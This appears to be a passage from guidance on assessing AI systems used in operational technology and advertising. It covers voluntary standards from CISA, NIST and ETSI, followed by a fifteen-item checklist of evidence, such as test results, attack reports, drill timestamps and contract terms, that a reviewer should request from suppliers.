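The guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is voluntary, as are NIST's taxonomy of attacks and its AI Risk Management Framework. CISA points operators to three documents from ETSI, a European standards body: baseline security requirements for AI, a guide to applying them, and a report on the data supply chain. CISA warns that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards that OT requires.

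The Media Rating Council's standards bind only the measurement companies that seek its accreditation, but an advertiser can make them, or any of the other documents, compulsory for a supplier by writing them into a contract. Following voluntary guidance is useful evidence of care, but it doesn't prove that an organisation has met its legal duties. A supplier that advertises "compliance with NIST" should say which document it means and who checked its compliance.

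### Evidence to ask for

A reviewer should ask for records and raw results rather than assurances:

1. A diagram from inputs to actions, with everyone who can write to each input and every action that needs no approval.
2. The model's version, its training period, its suppliers, and a record of the data behind each update.
3. Results from every test stage, including failures, and the reason for moving to the next stage.
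4. Unserved load, unsafe states, wrongful charges or lost revenue, with and without an attack, for the worst case as well as the average.
5. The same results for the simplest alternative, such as a range alarm or last week's demand.
6. An attack report that states what the testers knew, what they could reach, how many queries and days they had, and the worst harm they caused.
7. Proof that their attacks worked on the undefended system, and a new test after each major fix.
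8. The number of alarms a week in normal operation and the share that were real.
9. Timestamps from a recent drill, from the start of the fault to confirmed containment.
10. Records of the last fallback drill and the last successful restoration of an old model.
11. For advertising, fraud and credit figures from several months after launch, and complaints from publishers whose traffic the filter blocked.
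12. A list of the personal and operational data the system keeps, with deletion dates and any privacy guarantee stated in full.
13. The contract terms on data use, fault notices, remote access and switching AI features off.
14. The laws that apply, who decided this, and the date of the next review.
15. A list of what nobody has tested, signed by the person who accepted the risk.
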